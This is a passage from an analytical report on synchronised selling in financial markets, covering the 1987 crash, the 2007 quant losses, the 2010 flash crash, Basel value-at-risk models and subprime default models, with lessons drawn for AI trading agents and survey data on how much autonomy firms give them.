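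A cruder calculation than theirs shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the insurers' sales alone would lower prices by 4%, and other investors lower their estimates by three-quarters of any fall they see. The formula for repeated rounds of selling then gives a final fall of $4\%/(1-0.75)=16\%$, although no one has learned anything new about the companies. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* reported that in Gennotte and Leland's model, insured assets worth 5% of the market could set off a 30% fall if nobody else knew of the insurers' plans. The economist Merton Miller suggested that announcing the sales in advance might have brought buyers in sooner. Ordinary put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price, would also have helped, because their market price would have shown how much protection investors wanted.

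Portfolio insurance wasn't a secret, which is a difficulty for the argument. According to Kyle and Obizhaeva's 2016 draft of *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share markets, had published a study of such a cascade months before the crash. On the day of the crash, academics were holding a conference about a possible "market meltdown". The argument can still hold if most investors knew about the strategy but couldn't tell how much of Monday's selling came from it. That seems plausible, since traders at the time saw orders without the reasons behind them.

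Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) offer an explanation of the 1987 crash based on the size of portfolio insurers' sales rather than on market confusion. They fitted a formula for price impact to more than 400,000 institutional orders in individual stocks. In their theory, selling 5% of a day's volume moves the whole market much further than it moves one stock, because a day in a busy market contains far more separate trading decisions. Portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion over four days, about two-thirds of an average day's trading in futures and shares together. The formula predicts that sales of this size would lower prices by about 17%, and the actual fall was 32%. The conventional assumption, that selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by 1%, predicts a fall of 0.6%.

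The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that price impact is proportional to the size of the sale. Other standard models, including one in which impact grows with the square root of size, predict a fall of 2% at most. According to the 2016 draft, the square root model generally fits ordinary orders better, though the proportional model fits slightly better for the very largest orders in the busiest stocks. (Kyle also worked on the Task Force's staff.) So the insurers' sales could have caused a large part of the crash if impact was proportional to size, which is a reasonable but disputed assumption.

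Kyle and Obizhaeva also found a case that does not fit the confusion theory well. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale secretly sold €50 billion of share index futures that a rogue trader had bought. Outsiders could not have known that these sales carried no information, so under the theory they should have caused an unusually large fall. European shares fell 9.4%, slightly less than the 10.8% that the formula predicts. The fall that accompanied the widely discussed sales of 1987 was almost twice the prediction.

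### The countries without portfolio insurance

*The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988) raised a different objection. Of 23 national share markets, 19 fell more than 20% that month, and in local currency the US fall was the fifth smallest. Portfolio insurance selling was confined to the United States. Markets fell less, on average, in countries with computer-directed trading than in those without it. The best predictor of a country's fall was how closely its market usually moved with the rest of the world, and once Roll took this into account, the trading arrangements explained very little. The steepest part of the crash began in Asia, hours before New York opened on Monday.

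Kyle and Obizhaeva reply that investors connect markets, so heavy selling in one country lowers prices elsewhere. In January 2008, markets in which Société Générale sold nothing performed much like those in which it sold. The timing of the 1987 crash doesn't rule out this explanation, because by the time Asian markets opened on Monday, US portfolio insurers had sold about $3.6 billion of futures and US shares had fallen about 10%.

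Roll's evidence strongly suggests that a country's market could crash in October 1987 without portfolio insurance. It is weaker evidence on whether portfolio insurers made the American crash worse, because a comparison of whole months across 23 countries can't show what happened when the futures market closed for 50 minutes on a Tuesday.

### August 2007: heavy losses and a calm index

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered some of the worst losses in their history, even though the US share market ended the week slightly higher. These funds bought shares that their models ranked highly and *sold short* those ranked poorly, which means they borrowed the shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. Combining the two was meant to protect the funds from movements in the overall market.

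That design gives no protection when similar funds hold the same shares. Suppose one fund has to close its positions quickly. It sells the shares it owns, which fall 3%, and buys back the shares it had sold short, which rise 3%. Another fund with $100 million of the same shares on each side loses $6 million. If it has only $25 million of its own capital, it has lost almost a quarter of that and may have to close positions too. None of this would show in the index.

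Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed this explanation in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners. It lost almost 7% from Tuesday to Thursday and made most of it back on Friday. They inferred that at least one large portfolio had been sold rapidly, perhaps to raise cash after losses in an unrelated market, and that the resulting losses forced other funds to reduce their positions. The quick rebound supports this inference, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect.

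Khandani and Lo's explanation is still an inference from prices. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the episode out of their study because there were no data on the size of the sales that started it. If Khandani and Lo are right, a stress test that shocks only the general level of share prices would miss this kind of risk, because the funds had almost no exposure to that level.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

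On the morning of 6 May 2010, the S&P 500 fell 3% amid rumours that Greece would default on its debts. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an automated program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of S&P 500 future, worth about $4.4 billion in total, for a single asset manager. The E-mini price fell 5.1% between 2:40 and 2:45 and recovered most of the loss within ten minutes.

That September, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published joint findings that focused on the program's selling rule. The findings are available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

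This rule treats high volume as a sign that the market can absorb more selling, which isn't always true. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If short-term traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. The official findings, as CNNMoney (2010) summarised them, describe something similar. *High-frequency traders*, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first absorbed the selling along with other buyers, and the program sold more as volume rose. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200.

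By then, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The program's sales averaged about $230 million a minute. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because new buy orders kept arriving, but they show how little was left to stop the price falling.

The CME's systems then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to rise when it resumed. The program went on selling until 2:51. Unlike in 1987, the price recovered while the mechanical selling continued. A shortage of buyers over a few minutes seems to explain the crash better than the total amount sold.

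A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their systems to pause after large price moves, and many of those systems paused at about the same time. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their level moments before. Each firm had a good reason to stop and check its data, but orderly trading required some of them to keep buying. The pauses were common triggers that made firms stop buying, whereas the insurers' formulas had made firms sell.

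### The dispute over what caused it

CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini market, replied that the 75,000 contracts were genuine hedging and that its markets had worked properly. It added, in a passage quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), that the order was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of volume while it was being carried out. The second figure is weak evidence that the order was harmless, because a program that aims for 9% of volume will end up near 9% whether the market is calm or collapsing.

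The 1.3% is harder to dismiss. Even Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, which predicts much larger effects than most, gives a fall of only 0.6% for an order of this size. They suspect speed made the difference. This order took about 20 minutes, while two of similar size in earlier months had taken five and six hours. Their formula doesn't include speed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini transaction on the day of the 2010 crash and the three days before. The 2010 version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six groups according to how they traded. High-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, and continued to hold small positions for short periods. This counts against the popular view that they panicked and abandoned the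 market. But a supervisor watching those firms for unusual behaviour would have missed the danger, because the same habits that worked on ordinary days left the market short of buyers in the crash.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasised the links between markets in a later paper, also called *The Flash Crash*. Arbitrageurs normally keep the E-mini in line with an exchange-traded fund that follows the same index, so buyers of the fund indirectly support the futures. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this arbitrage broke down around the crash, leaving fewer buyers to absorb the selling in the E-mini. This breakdown resembles the one on the afternoon of 19 October 1987.

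In 2015 US authorities named another possible contributor to the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London. They charged him with *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply and demand. He pleaded guilty in 2016. On the day of the crash his orders at times made up a fifth or more of the visible offers to sell E-minis. They may have made the market look weaker and discouraged buyers, but his plea doesn't establish that there would have been no crash without him. He had used similar methods on many other days when no such crash occurred.

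### Comparing the three episodes

| | October 1987 | August 2007 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Trade figures and a proposed tax change | Probably one forced sale | One large, fast order on a nervous day |
| Common element | Selling formulas tied to prices | The same holdings | Small inventories and automatic pauses among buyers |
| Length of the fall | Four trading days | Three days | About five minutes in the E-mini |
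| Recovery | Weeks and months | Mostly on the fourth day | About ten minutes in the E-mini |

Many large investors followed nearly the same selling rule in the 1987 crash but not in the 2010 flash crash, which began with a single seller. To anticipate the flash crash, a test would have needed to look for firms likely to stop buying together, as well as agents likely to sell together.

The crash of 1929 suggests that slowing the sales can reduce the fall in prices. Relative to the US economy, forced selling by investors who had borrowed to buy shares was about four times as large in October 1929 as portfolio insurers' sales were in 1987. Prices fell 25%, less than in 1987. Kyle and Obizhaeva think one reason is that New York bankers and the New York Fed kept credit available, which allowed brokers to spread the sales over about five weeks. They also point out that markets were less connected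 in the 1920s, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of slower selling.

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often synchronised selling leads to a crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva chose theirs because figures on the selling became public afterwards, which tends to happen only when something has gone badly wrong. In their 2016 draft, they estimate that orders as exceptional as the one in May 2010 should occur several times a year, and evidently most of these pass without a crash. The Money Illusion's *The 1987 stock market crash; myths and reality* (2013) rejects every theory of the 1987 crash, arguing that each implies similar crashes that never came. That goes too far, since a strategy might be dangerous only when it is used on a large scale and buyers are scarce. Still, the right rules would be very different if three in ten episodes of similar selling led to a crash than if three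 in ten thousand did. Estimating the rate requires studying the days when firms sold together and the market did not crash.

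## Evidence from common risk models under the Basel rules

Bank risk models provide a longer record than the crashes do, mostly from quiet years. Since 1998 the largest banks have been able to use models to set the capital they hold against trading risk, and these models all estimate Value-at-Risk (VaR). Some economists warned that this shared method would make banks sell at the same time. Banks keep daily records of their VaR forecasts and trading results, so other economists could look for signs of such selling.

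### How banks came to use their own models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the international rules on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Its 1988 accord set fixed charges for broad classes of loan. A 1996 amendment added a charge for trading losses, and from January 1998 banks could calculate it with their own VaR models instead of a standard formula. Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, explains that the banks' own models gave lower charges, so their use became widespread. The share of banks and securities houses in the Committee's survey that reported VaR figures rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001.

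The rules let each bank design its own model, but the model had to estimate value-at-risk (VaR), defined as the loss over ten trading days that the bank should exceed only 1% of the time, using at least a year of data. The capital charge was normally at least three times the average VaR of the past 60 trading days. If a bank's daily losses exceeded its VaR more than four times in a year, its supervisor could raise the multiplier from three to as much as four. Banks also had to use the same VaR forecasts in running the business, so traders worked with the regulatory measure too.

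Basel II, which the Basel Committee agreed on in 2004, extended the idea to loans. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could set its capital for credit risk using its own ratings of borrowers. The bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default and had to hold more capital against loans to riskier borrowers.

### The selling rule

Many banks also give their traders a VaR limit. If daily returns follow a bell curve, a loss larger than 2.33 standard deviations should occur on 1% of days. For a position worth $W$ with daily volatility $\sigma$ (the standard deviation of its returns) and a limit $L$, this gives

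$$\text{VaR}=2.33\,\sigma W,\qquad W_{\max}=\frac{L}{2.33\,\sigma}$$

A $10 million limit on one-day VaR therefore allows a position of about $429 million when volatility is 1% a day, and about $215 million when it is 2%. If volatility doubles, a trader at the limit has to sell half the position, even if she thinks the assets have become a bargain.

Two things reduce the selling that the rule forces when volatility rises. First, a trader may hold less than her limit. If she holds only $215 million when volatility is 1%, volatility can double before she has to sell anything. Second, the bank can't observe $\sigma$ directly and has to estimate it from past returns, so its estimate lags behind a jump in volatility. Suppose volatility jumps from 1% to 2% and stays there for 20 trading days. A model that gives equal weight to the last 250 days raises its estimate by only 11%, so a bank at its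 limit sells 10% of its position. If the same bank used a model that gives each day 6% less weight than the day after it, the estimate would rise by 77% and the bank would sell 43%, about four times as much.

The capital charge reacts even more slowly. If a bank's VaR doubled overnight and stayed there, the 60-day average would raise the charge by less than 2% on the first day and double it only after 60 trading days. Any rapid selling is therefore more likely to come from traders' limits than from the Basel charge.

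### The warning

The best-known statement of the danger is *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), written by seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics. They predicted that the Basel II proposals would make crises more likely. Their argument has several premises, some better supported by evidence than others.

The argument starts from the claim that traders partly create the risk they are trying to measure. A VaR model assumes that forecasting volatility doesn't change it, but a trader who forecasts high volatility sells, and the sale moves the price. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) expresses this as a fixed point, the level at which the risk traders perceive produces an equal amount of actual risk. Suppose news causes daily volatility of 0.6%, and traders' reactions add 0.4 times whatever volatility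 they expect. The market settles at 1%. If volatility from news rises to 0.9%, the market settles at 1.5%, so a 0.3-point increase from news raises total volatility by 0.5 points. The premise is hard to dispute, but the size of the effect is an open question.

Daníelsson and colleagues also argued that banks become more alike in a crisis. In calm markets, the trades of people with different positions and risk tolerance roughly cancel out. Under stress, banks with similar risk models may try to protect themselves in similar ways. The paper's example was the dollar's fall from 131 to 112 yen in two days in October 1998. Banks, hedge funds and ordinary companies had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets. When the dollar weakened after Russia's default that August, their stop-loss orders went off together. The episode is good evidence that common positions and common triggers can crash a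 market. It is much weaker evidence about VaR models, since those investors were alike mainly because they had all chosen a popular trade.

The third premise concerns buyers. A VaR limit restrains the investors most willing to take risks, who would otherwise buy when cautious investors have to sell. Zigrand, Daníelsson and Shin (2001), in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, simulated a market with and without such limits. With the limits, prices were lower and more volatile, and slumps were deeper and lasted longer. According to Daníelsson and colleagues, the limits could also break down a market that would otherwise have survived.

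The economist Avinash Persaud joined the premises into a vicious circle: volatility rises, banks breach their VaR limits and sell, and their sales raise volatility again. Persaud (2000), in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, called the interaction between herding and market-sensitive risk management disturbing. In *The folly of Value-at-Risk* (2002), a lecture, he added that the spread of VaR from banks to fund managers and insurers was itself creating risk. If the third premise is right, this matters a great deal, because insurers and pension funds with long horizons are natural buyers when banks must sell. (Researchers have since simulated insurers that share risk models.)

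Daníelsson and colleagues thought it useful for banks to report their positions to a regulator, who could then set better charges or supply cash early. They were less sure that the regulator should publish the totals. Publication might prevent a crisis caused by ignorance, but it would also give every bank the same information and make them act more alike. They were therefore more cautious about public disclosure than Merton Miller, who suggested that portfolio insurers announce their sales in advance.

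They objected to building regulation on VaR, not to regulation itself, and predicted that regulators would find the models least useful when they needed them most. Danielsson (2002) argued more generally in *The Emperor has no clothes* that statistics from stable times give little guidance in a crisis, because the market's own behaviour produces the data.

### Did banks' trading results move together?

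Banks must own the same assets before they can all sell them. Otherwise, one bank might buy what another is forced to sell. Outsiders can't see banks' positions, but banks with similar positions should make and lose money at the same time.

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses confidential daily results from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. The correlations between pairs of banks' daily profits ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, and most were below 0.2. They were low even from August to October 1998, when Russia's default and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management shook markets. Correlations between five-day profits were roughly twice as high, perhaps because a shock reaches different markets on different days. The correlations between the banks' value-at-risk forecasts were negative as often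 as positive.

Jorion studied the quarterly reports of 11 US banks over a longer period, using trading revenues from 1995 to 2003 and Basel market-risk charges from 1998 to 2003. The average correlation between banks was 0.163 for revenues and −0.033 for changes in the charges. Splitting revenues by market did not reveal a common bet either. The average correlation was 0.069 for bonds and other interest-rate trading, 0.073 for currencies and 0.149 for shares. He also found no clear rise in the volatility of trading revenues after banks began to use VaR to calculate capital requirements in 1998. Revenues became more volatile at six banks and less volatile at five. He concluded that the vicious-circle argument had no empirical support.

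That conclusion is too strong, partly because even an average correlation of 0.163 weakens diversification considerably. Jorion calculated that the volatility of the banks' average revenue would have been 0.46% if the banks were uncorrelated and 1.13% if they were perfectly correlated. It was actually 0.64%. Since variance is volatility squared, the variance was almost twice what uncorrelated banks would have produced, so the 11 banks diversified the system about as well as five or six uncorrelated ones. The average also gives every bank equal weight, although the two largest trading operations, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, had a correlation of 0.709 and held 69% of the group's trading assets. Jorion acknowledged that this might be a concern, but thought it didn't threaten the system because trading was a small part of US banks' total risk.

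The VaR figures have a different problem, because a flat VaR is consistent with heavy selling as well as with none. Jorion noted that the 11 banks' combined charge rose by only 4.5% in the third quarter of 1998, when, according to critics, VaR was forcing banks to sell. But a bank that obeys a VaR limit keeps its VaR steady by selling when volatility rises. In the example, the trader's VaR is $10 million both before and after she sells half her position. Jorion acknowledged that volatility might have risen while banks cut positions. Only data on positions could show whether they did.

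In Berkowitz and O'Brien's data, five of the six banks' daily profits were between 1.6 and 2.3 times as volatile from August to October 1998 as over the whole period. Yet among the five banks whose losses exceeded VaR, average VaR ended up between 20% lower and 30% higher than in the previous three months. If the banks had sold enough to offset the rise in market volatility, their profits would not have become so volatile. More likely, their models were slow to reflect the rise.

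The banks' models were slow to respond to changes in volatility, which may have protected the market. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' forecasts with those of a GARCH model, a standard model that updates its volatility estimate after each day's result. For four of those five banks, the GARCH estimate of VaR rose by 80% to 250%. A bank at its limit would have had to sell 44% of its position after a rise of 80%, and 71% after a rise of 250%. The GARCH model was better at forecasting changes in volatility, but the market might well have fallen further if the banks had all used it to set their positions.

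### What calm years can reveal about a crisis

The warning was that banks that differ in normal times become alike under stress. Low average correlations are consistent with this, since most of the record covers normal times. They are evidence against the cruder claim that VaR makes banks hold the same positions all the time. Jorion acknowledged that his sample was too short to study correlations in extreme conditions and that quarterly figures could hide risks from fast trading.

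The timing of the largest losses is more informative. Together, Berkowitz and O'Brien's six banks supplied about 3,640 daily results. A well-calibrated 99% model should have produced about 36 losses beyond VaR, and the banks had 16. Their models therefore looked cautious. But 14 of the 16 occurred from August to October 1998:

| Period | Daily results | Expected losses beyond VaR | Actual losses beyond VaR |
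|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 1998 | 385 | 4 | 14 |
| All other months | 3,255 | 33 | 2 |

Five of the six banks had at least one such loss in those three months, although a supervisor would have judged them nearly unrelated from their daily correlations. Those correlations were therefore a poor guide to whether the banks would get into trouble at about the same time. The timing of the losses doesn't establish that the banks sold together, since a large outside shock can hit very different portfolios.

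The same pattern appeared on a larger scale a decade later. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that large banks' VaR figures were highly conservative before the 2008 financial crisis, but that losses beyond VaR were excessive and clustered during it. The Basel Committee acknowledged that trading capital had been too low to absorb the losses and revised the rules in 2009. Part of the capital charge now depends on the 12 months in which the bank's current portfolio would have lost most. Basel Committee standards require banks to choose those months from a period going back at least to 2007. This should make the charge less procyclical, because it reflects crisis conditions even when markets are quiet. It may also lead many banks to prepare for the same past crisis.

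### The same portfolio in many banks

Profits depend on both a bank's positions and its model. To isolate the effect of the models, the Basel Committee gave many banks the same imaginary portfolios and asked each to calculate the risk.

The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) describes the first exercise, in which fifteen banks took part. The portfolios were mostly simple, but the highest capital figures were far above the lowest. About a quarter of the variation in capital figures for the main diversified portfolio came from the different multipliers that supervisors applied. A few modelling choices explained most of the variation that came from the models.

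The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports the results of the second exercise, which included more realistic and complex portfolios. Seventeen banks from nine countries ran their models for two weeks in June 2013, and supervisors visited six of them to find out why the results differed. For the broadest portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million at one bank to €19.7 million at another. Setting every supervisor's multiplier to three left the range unchanged, so this time nearly all the variation came from the banks' models.

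The banks followed the same rule but had to make many choices in applying it. The most important for VaR were the length of the data period and the method for combining general market risk with the risk of particular securities. When the Committee recalculated VaR using the same data period and the same methods for scaling to ten days and finding the 1% loss, variation between banks fell by only about a third. The remaining variation came from the profit and loss histories that each bank had calculated for the identical portfolio. These histories depend on choices such as which past prices to use and how to value a complex contract.

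Banks also disagreed about how far risks offset one another. Combining the separate portfolios reduced total VaR by between 60% and 87%, depending on the bank's model. If the separate VaRs add up to €100, the combined VaR is €40 at the low end of that range and €13 at the high end, a threefold difference.

So a shared rule need not produce identical models. But the exercise measured the level of risk, and synchronised selling depends on changes in the estimates. Suppose one bank's model puts a portfolio's VaR at $6 million and another's puts it at $18 million, and each bank has set its limit to match its own figure. If volatility doubles and both estimates double, both banks must sell half the portfolio to get back within their limits. Two weeks of data from one June are not enough to show whether the 17 models would have moved together in a crisis. The importance of the data period is mildly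 reassuring, since banks whose models use different periods would at least sell at different speeds.

Even that variety may be shrinking. The Committee wrote that some diversity in modelling was desirable, because identical models could add to instability. But it also thought large differences undermined confidence in capital ratios, so it recommended narrowing the banks' choices. The European Union's banking regulator, the EBA, now repeats the exercise every year. EBA (2026) reported that variation in VaR among 43 banks remained at historically low levels, and presented greater consistency as progress. That is true for a supervisor checking whether one bank understates its risk, but the same figures could be bad news for a supervisor worried about synchronised selling. Regulators have no agreed measure of how much variety is enough.

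### When capital charges rise on many loans at once

For loans, the warning was that model-based charges would lead to too much lending in booms and too little in recessions. Suppose a bank has £80 million of capital for its business loans and the charge is 8%, so it can lend £1 billion. If a recession raises its estimates of default risk and the average charge rises to 8.5%, the same capital supports only £941 million of loans. Unless the bank raises capital or has some to spare, it must cut lending by 6%, and other banks with model-based charges face the same pressure at the same time.

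Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Paul Wachtel tested this in *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2016). German banks began gradually moving their loan portfolios to the model-based approach in 2007. When the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, capital charges on some business loans moved with the banks' estimates of default, while charges on others were still fixed. The economists could compare the two types of loan, even when both were to the same company, which helps to separate the effect of the rule from that of a weakening borrower.

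After the shock, charges on the model-based loans rose by about half a percentage point. Banks cut those loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans with fixed charges. The effect on companies' total borrowing was larger, which suggests that companies couldn't easily replace the lost credit elsewhere.

This is probably the best evidence that a Basel model rule can synchronise decisions. The banks' models could differ as long as they all raised their default estimates in a downturn, as any sensible model would. The study covers one country and one severe shock. It measures the difference between two kinds of loan, so it doesn't show what share of the total fall in lending the rule caused. Banks' models have since become somewhat more alike. The EBA found that variation in their default estimates declined in several classes of loan between 2015 and 2024.

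### Default models that failed once lenders relied on them

A model can also become wrong because people use it. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) documents this in US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) made from 1997 to 2006. Lenders increasingly sold these mortgages to investors, who saw a few reported facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score, but not what a loan officer might learn from an interview, such as that the borrower was about to lose her job. Once investors paid according to the reported facts alone, lenders had little reason to collect or act on other information.

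In an invented example, half of all applicants with a certain credit score have secure jobs and default 4% of the time, while the other half have insecure jobs and default 12% of the time. A lender that keeps its loans screens applicants carefully, so nine in ten of its borrowers have secure jobs and its default rate is 4.8%. A statistician who sees only the scores and defaults estimates a 4.8% default risk for this score. Lenders then start selling their loans and stop screening applicants, so half of the borrowers now have insecure jobs. The default rate rises to 8%, but the reported scores stay the same.

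The real data fitted this account. As lenders sold more of their mortgages, the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default, because it reflected less of what the lender could have known. A model fitted to years when lenders sold few loans predicted too few defaults in years when they sold many. The shortfall was largest among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. Falling house prices also contributed to defaults, but they don't obviously explain this pattern of errors.

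Everyone who used the reported facts in the same way made the same error. Comparing their forecasts would not have exposed it, because the forecasts would all have agreed. Testing the model on older loans wouldn't have helped either, since it had been accurate for those.

### What carries over to AI agents

Value-at-risk (VaR) limits also apply directly to AI agents. They are shared triggers outside an agent's model, so a stress test needs to include the limits that firms put around their agents.

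Supervisors could adapt the hypothetical-portfolio exercises to AI agents by giving many of them the same holdings and the same news. They would learn more from how much each agent changes its position after the news than from its starting position, because agents with very different starting positions can react identically. Low correlations in ordinary trading would offer little reassurance, as was true for the six banks in 1998.

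The mortgage case is a warning about training data. An agent trained on markets where people did most of the trading has learned how people respond to a fall in prices. If agents come to do most of the trading, the market's response may change, and every agent trained on the old data could be wrong in the same direction. Retraining would help only once there were new data, which might not exist until after the first bad episode.

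The variety among banks' VaR models is less relevant to AI agents. Banks built much of their own systems and calculated their own price histories, which caused most of the differences in the 2013 exercise. Firms that rent the same language model do much less of this work themselves. Their instructions, data and limits may still differ, but the threefold range among VaR models is not evidence that AI agents will vary as much.

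AI agents may also lack the delays that slowed banks' reactions. The Basel rules required banks to use at least a year of data and average their VaR over 60 days, while an agent can respond to a headline in seconds. A bank in breach of its limit could add capital, or its managers could approve a temporary exception, but an agent authorized only to trade can comply only by trading.

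## What data from automated markets show

Few AI agents are allowed to trade or lend on their own, so there is almost no market data on how they behave as a group. The closest available data cover older trading algorithms and what happened when investors suddenly lost access to a chatbot.

### How much authority AI agents have

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's October survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in which only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to help people make decisions. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, for tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or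 approving outcomes for customers.

Other surveys seem to contradict this. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with the Bank's 2%. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of autonomy. A survey that counted any degree of autonomy would also include the 46% of firms in the Bank's survey whose agents could act within set rules.

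The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of financial firms worldwide were using agents, but more than half of these were still running pilots. About two in five firms used AI for "trading and portfolio intelligence", and 54% used it for credit risk modelling. Both figures cover every kind of AI, including tools used only for analysis, so they don't show how many agents could place an order or approve a loan.

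The 2024 and 2026 figures measure different things, so they don't show whether the use of autonomous AI has changed. According to The Stack, 2% of AI uses in UK finance involved fully autonomous decisions in 2024, while the 2026 figure is 2% of firms. If every firm had 50 AI systems and one of them was fully autonomous, the 2024 measure would give 2% and the 2026 measure 100%.

The evidence on trading itself is more consistent. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026) draws on discussions with members of the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets. It found no fully autonomous AI trading. The most common arrangement was still the one Hall described in 2024, in which an AI model passes its forecasts to ordinary code. Separate controls limited the size and price of orders. The members have an interest in describing their controls as sound, but 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*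 (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades.

An AI model can synchronise trades without having authority to make them. In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses a language model to turn news and central bank statements into a score for market sentiment. The score goes into the dealer's forecasting models, which feed the algorithms that set its prices. If ten dealers got their scores from the same language model, their prices could shift together even though conventional algorithms set them.

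Language models can also write conventional programs. *Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic's Claude and similar models were helping banks build bots that quickly answer clients' requests for currency prices. These bots need not contain a language model, but banks that use the same model to write them may end up with similar bots.

Human approval helps only if people sometimes refuse. If agents at ten funds all recommend selling and each manager accepts nine recommendations in ten, nine funds will sell on average. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubted that a person could realistically approve every action, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

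The Bank of England judged in April 2025 that the use of AI in credit risk management was still at an early stage overall. Some lenders used established machine-learning methods to screen applicants, score them and set interest rates. These are scoring models rather than agents, but lenders that use the same model can still refuse the same people.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

In the Bank's 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers, according to Lewis Silkin (2024). DIGIT reported that by 2026 the top three had 79% of cloud and computing relationships. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

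Cloud concentration makes shared outages more likely, but a supervisor can't use it to judge whether agents will decide alike, because very different models can run in the same data centre. The figures for model suppliers are more relevant. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on outside foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57%, Anthropic 35% and the Chinese company DeepSeek 15%. These shares total well over 100%, so many firms must use more than one supplier.

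If 76% of firms use OpenAI, the chance that two firms picked at random both do is about 58%. The chance that both make trading decisions with the same OpenAI model is certainly lower, since one firm may use it for customer service and the other for coding. A stress test would need this second figure, but no survey here measures it.

Firms may not know enough about their AI systems to supply this information. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of the firms in the Bank's 2026 survey said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. A fund can't tell a supervisor that it shares a model with its competitors if its software supplier hasn't told it which model the software uses.

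### When trading algorithms acted alike

Older trading algorithms are much better documented. In 2003, computers began trading on an electronic market that handled most dealer-to-dealer trading among the dollar, euro and yen. Its records show whether a person or a computer was on each side of a trade. Alain Chaboud and three co-authors studied these records through 2007 in *Rise of the Machines* (2014).

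The records didn't identify individual firms, so the economists used an indirect measure of how alike the computers' trading was. Suppose computers post half of all offers and accept half. If traders met at random, a quarter of trades would have a computer on both sides. But computers that all want to buy at the same moment can't trade with one another, so that share would fall. In the data, computers traded with one another less often than they would have under random matching, which suggests that their strategies were less varied than people's.

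On average, algorithmic trading seems to have improved prices. As it grew, riskless profits from inconsistencies among the three exchange rates became rarer, and recent price changes became less useful for predicting the next one. In a 2009 version of the study, the economists also found no evidence that algorithmic trading raised volatility. If anything, more algorithmic trading was associated with lower volatility. Because volatile days may themselves attract algorithms, they based this analysis on changes in the share of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading, which shouldn't depend on the day's news.

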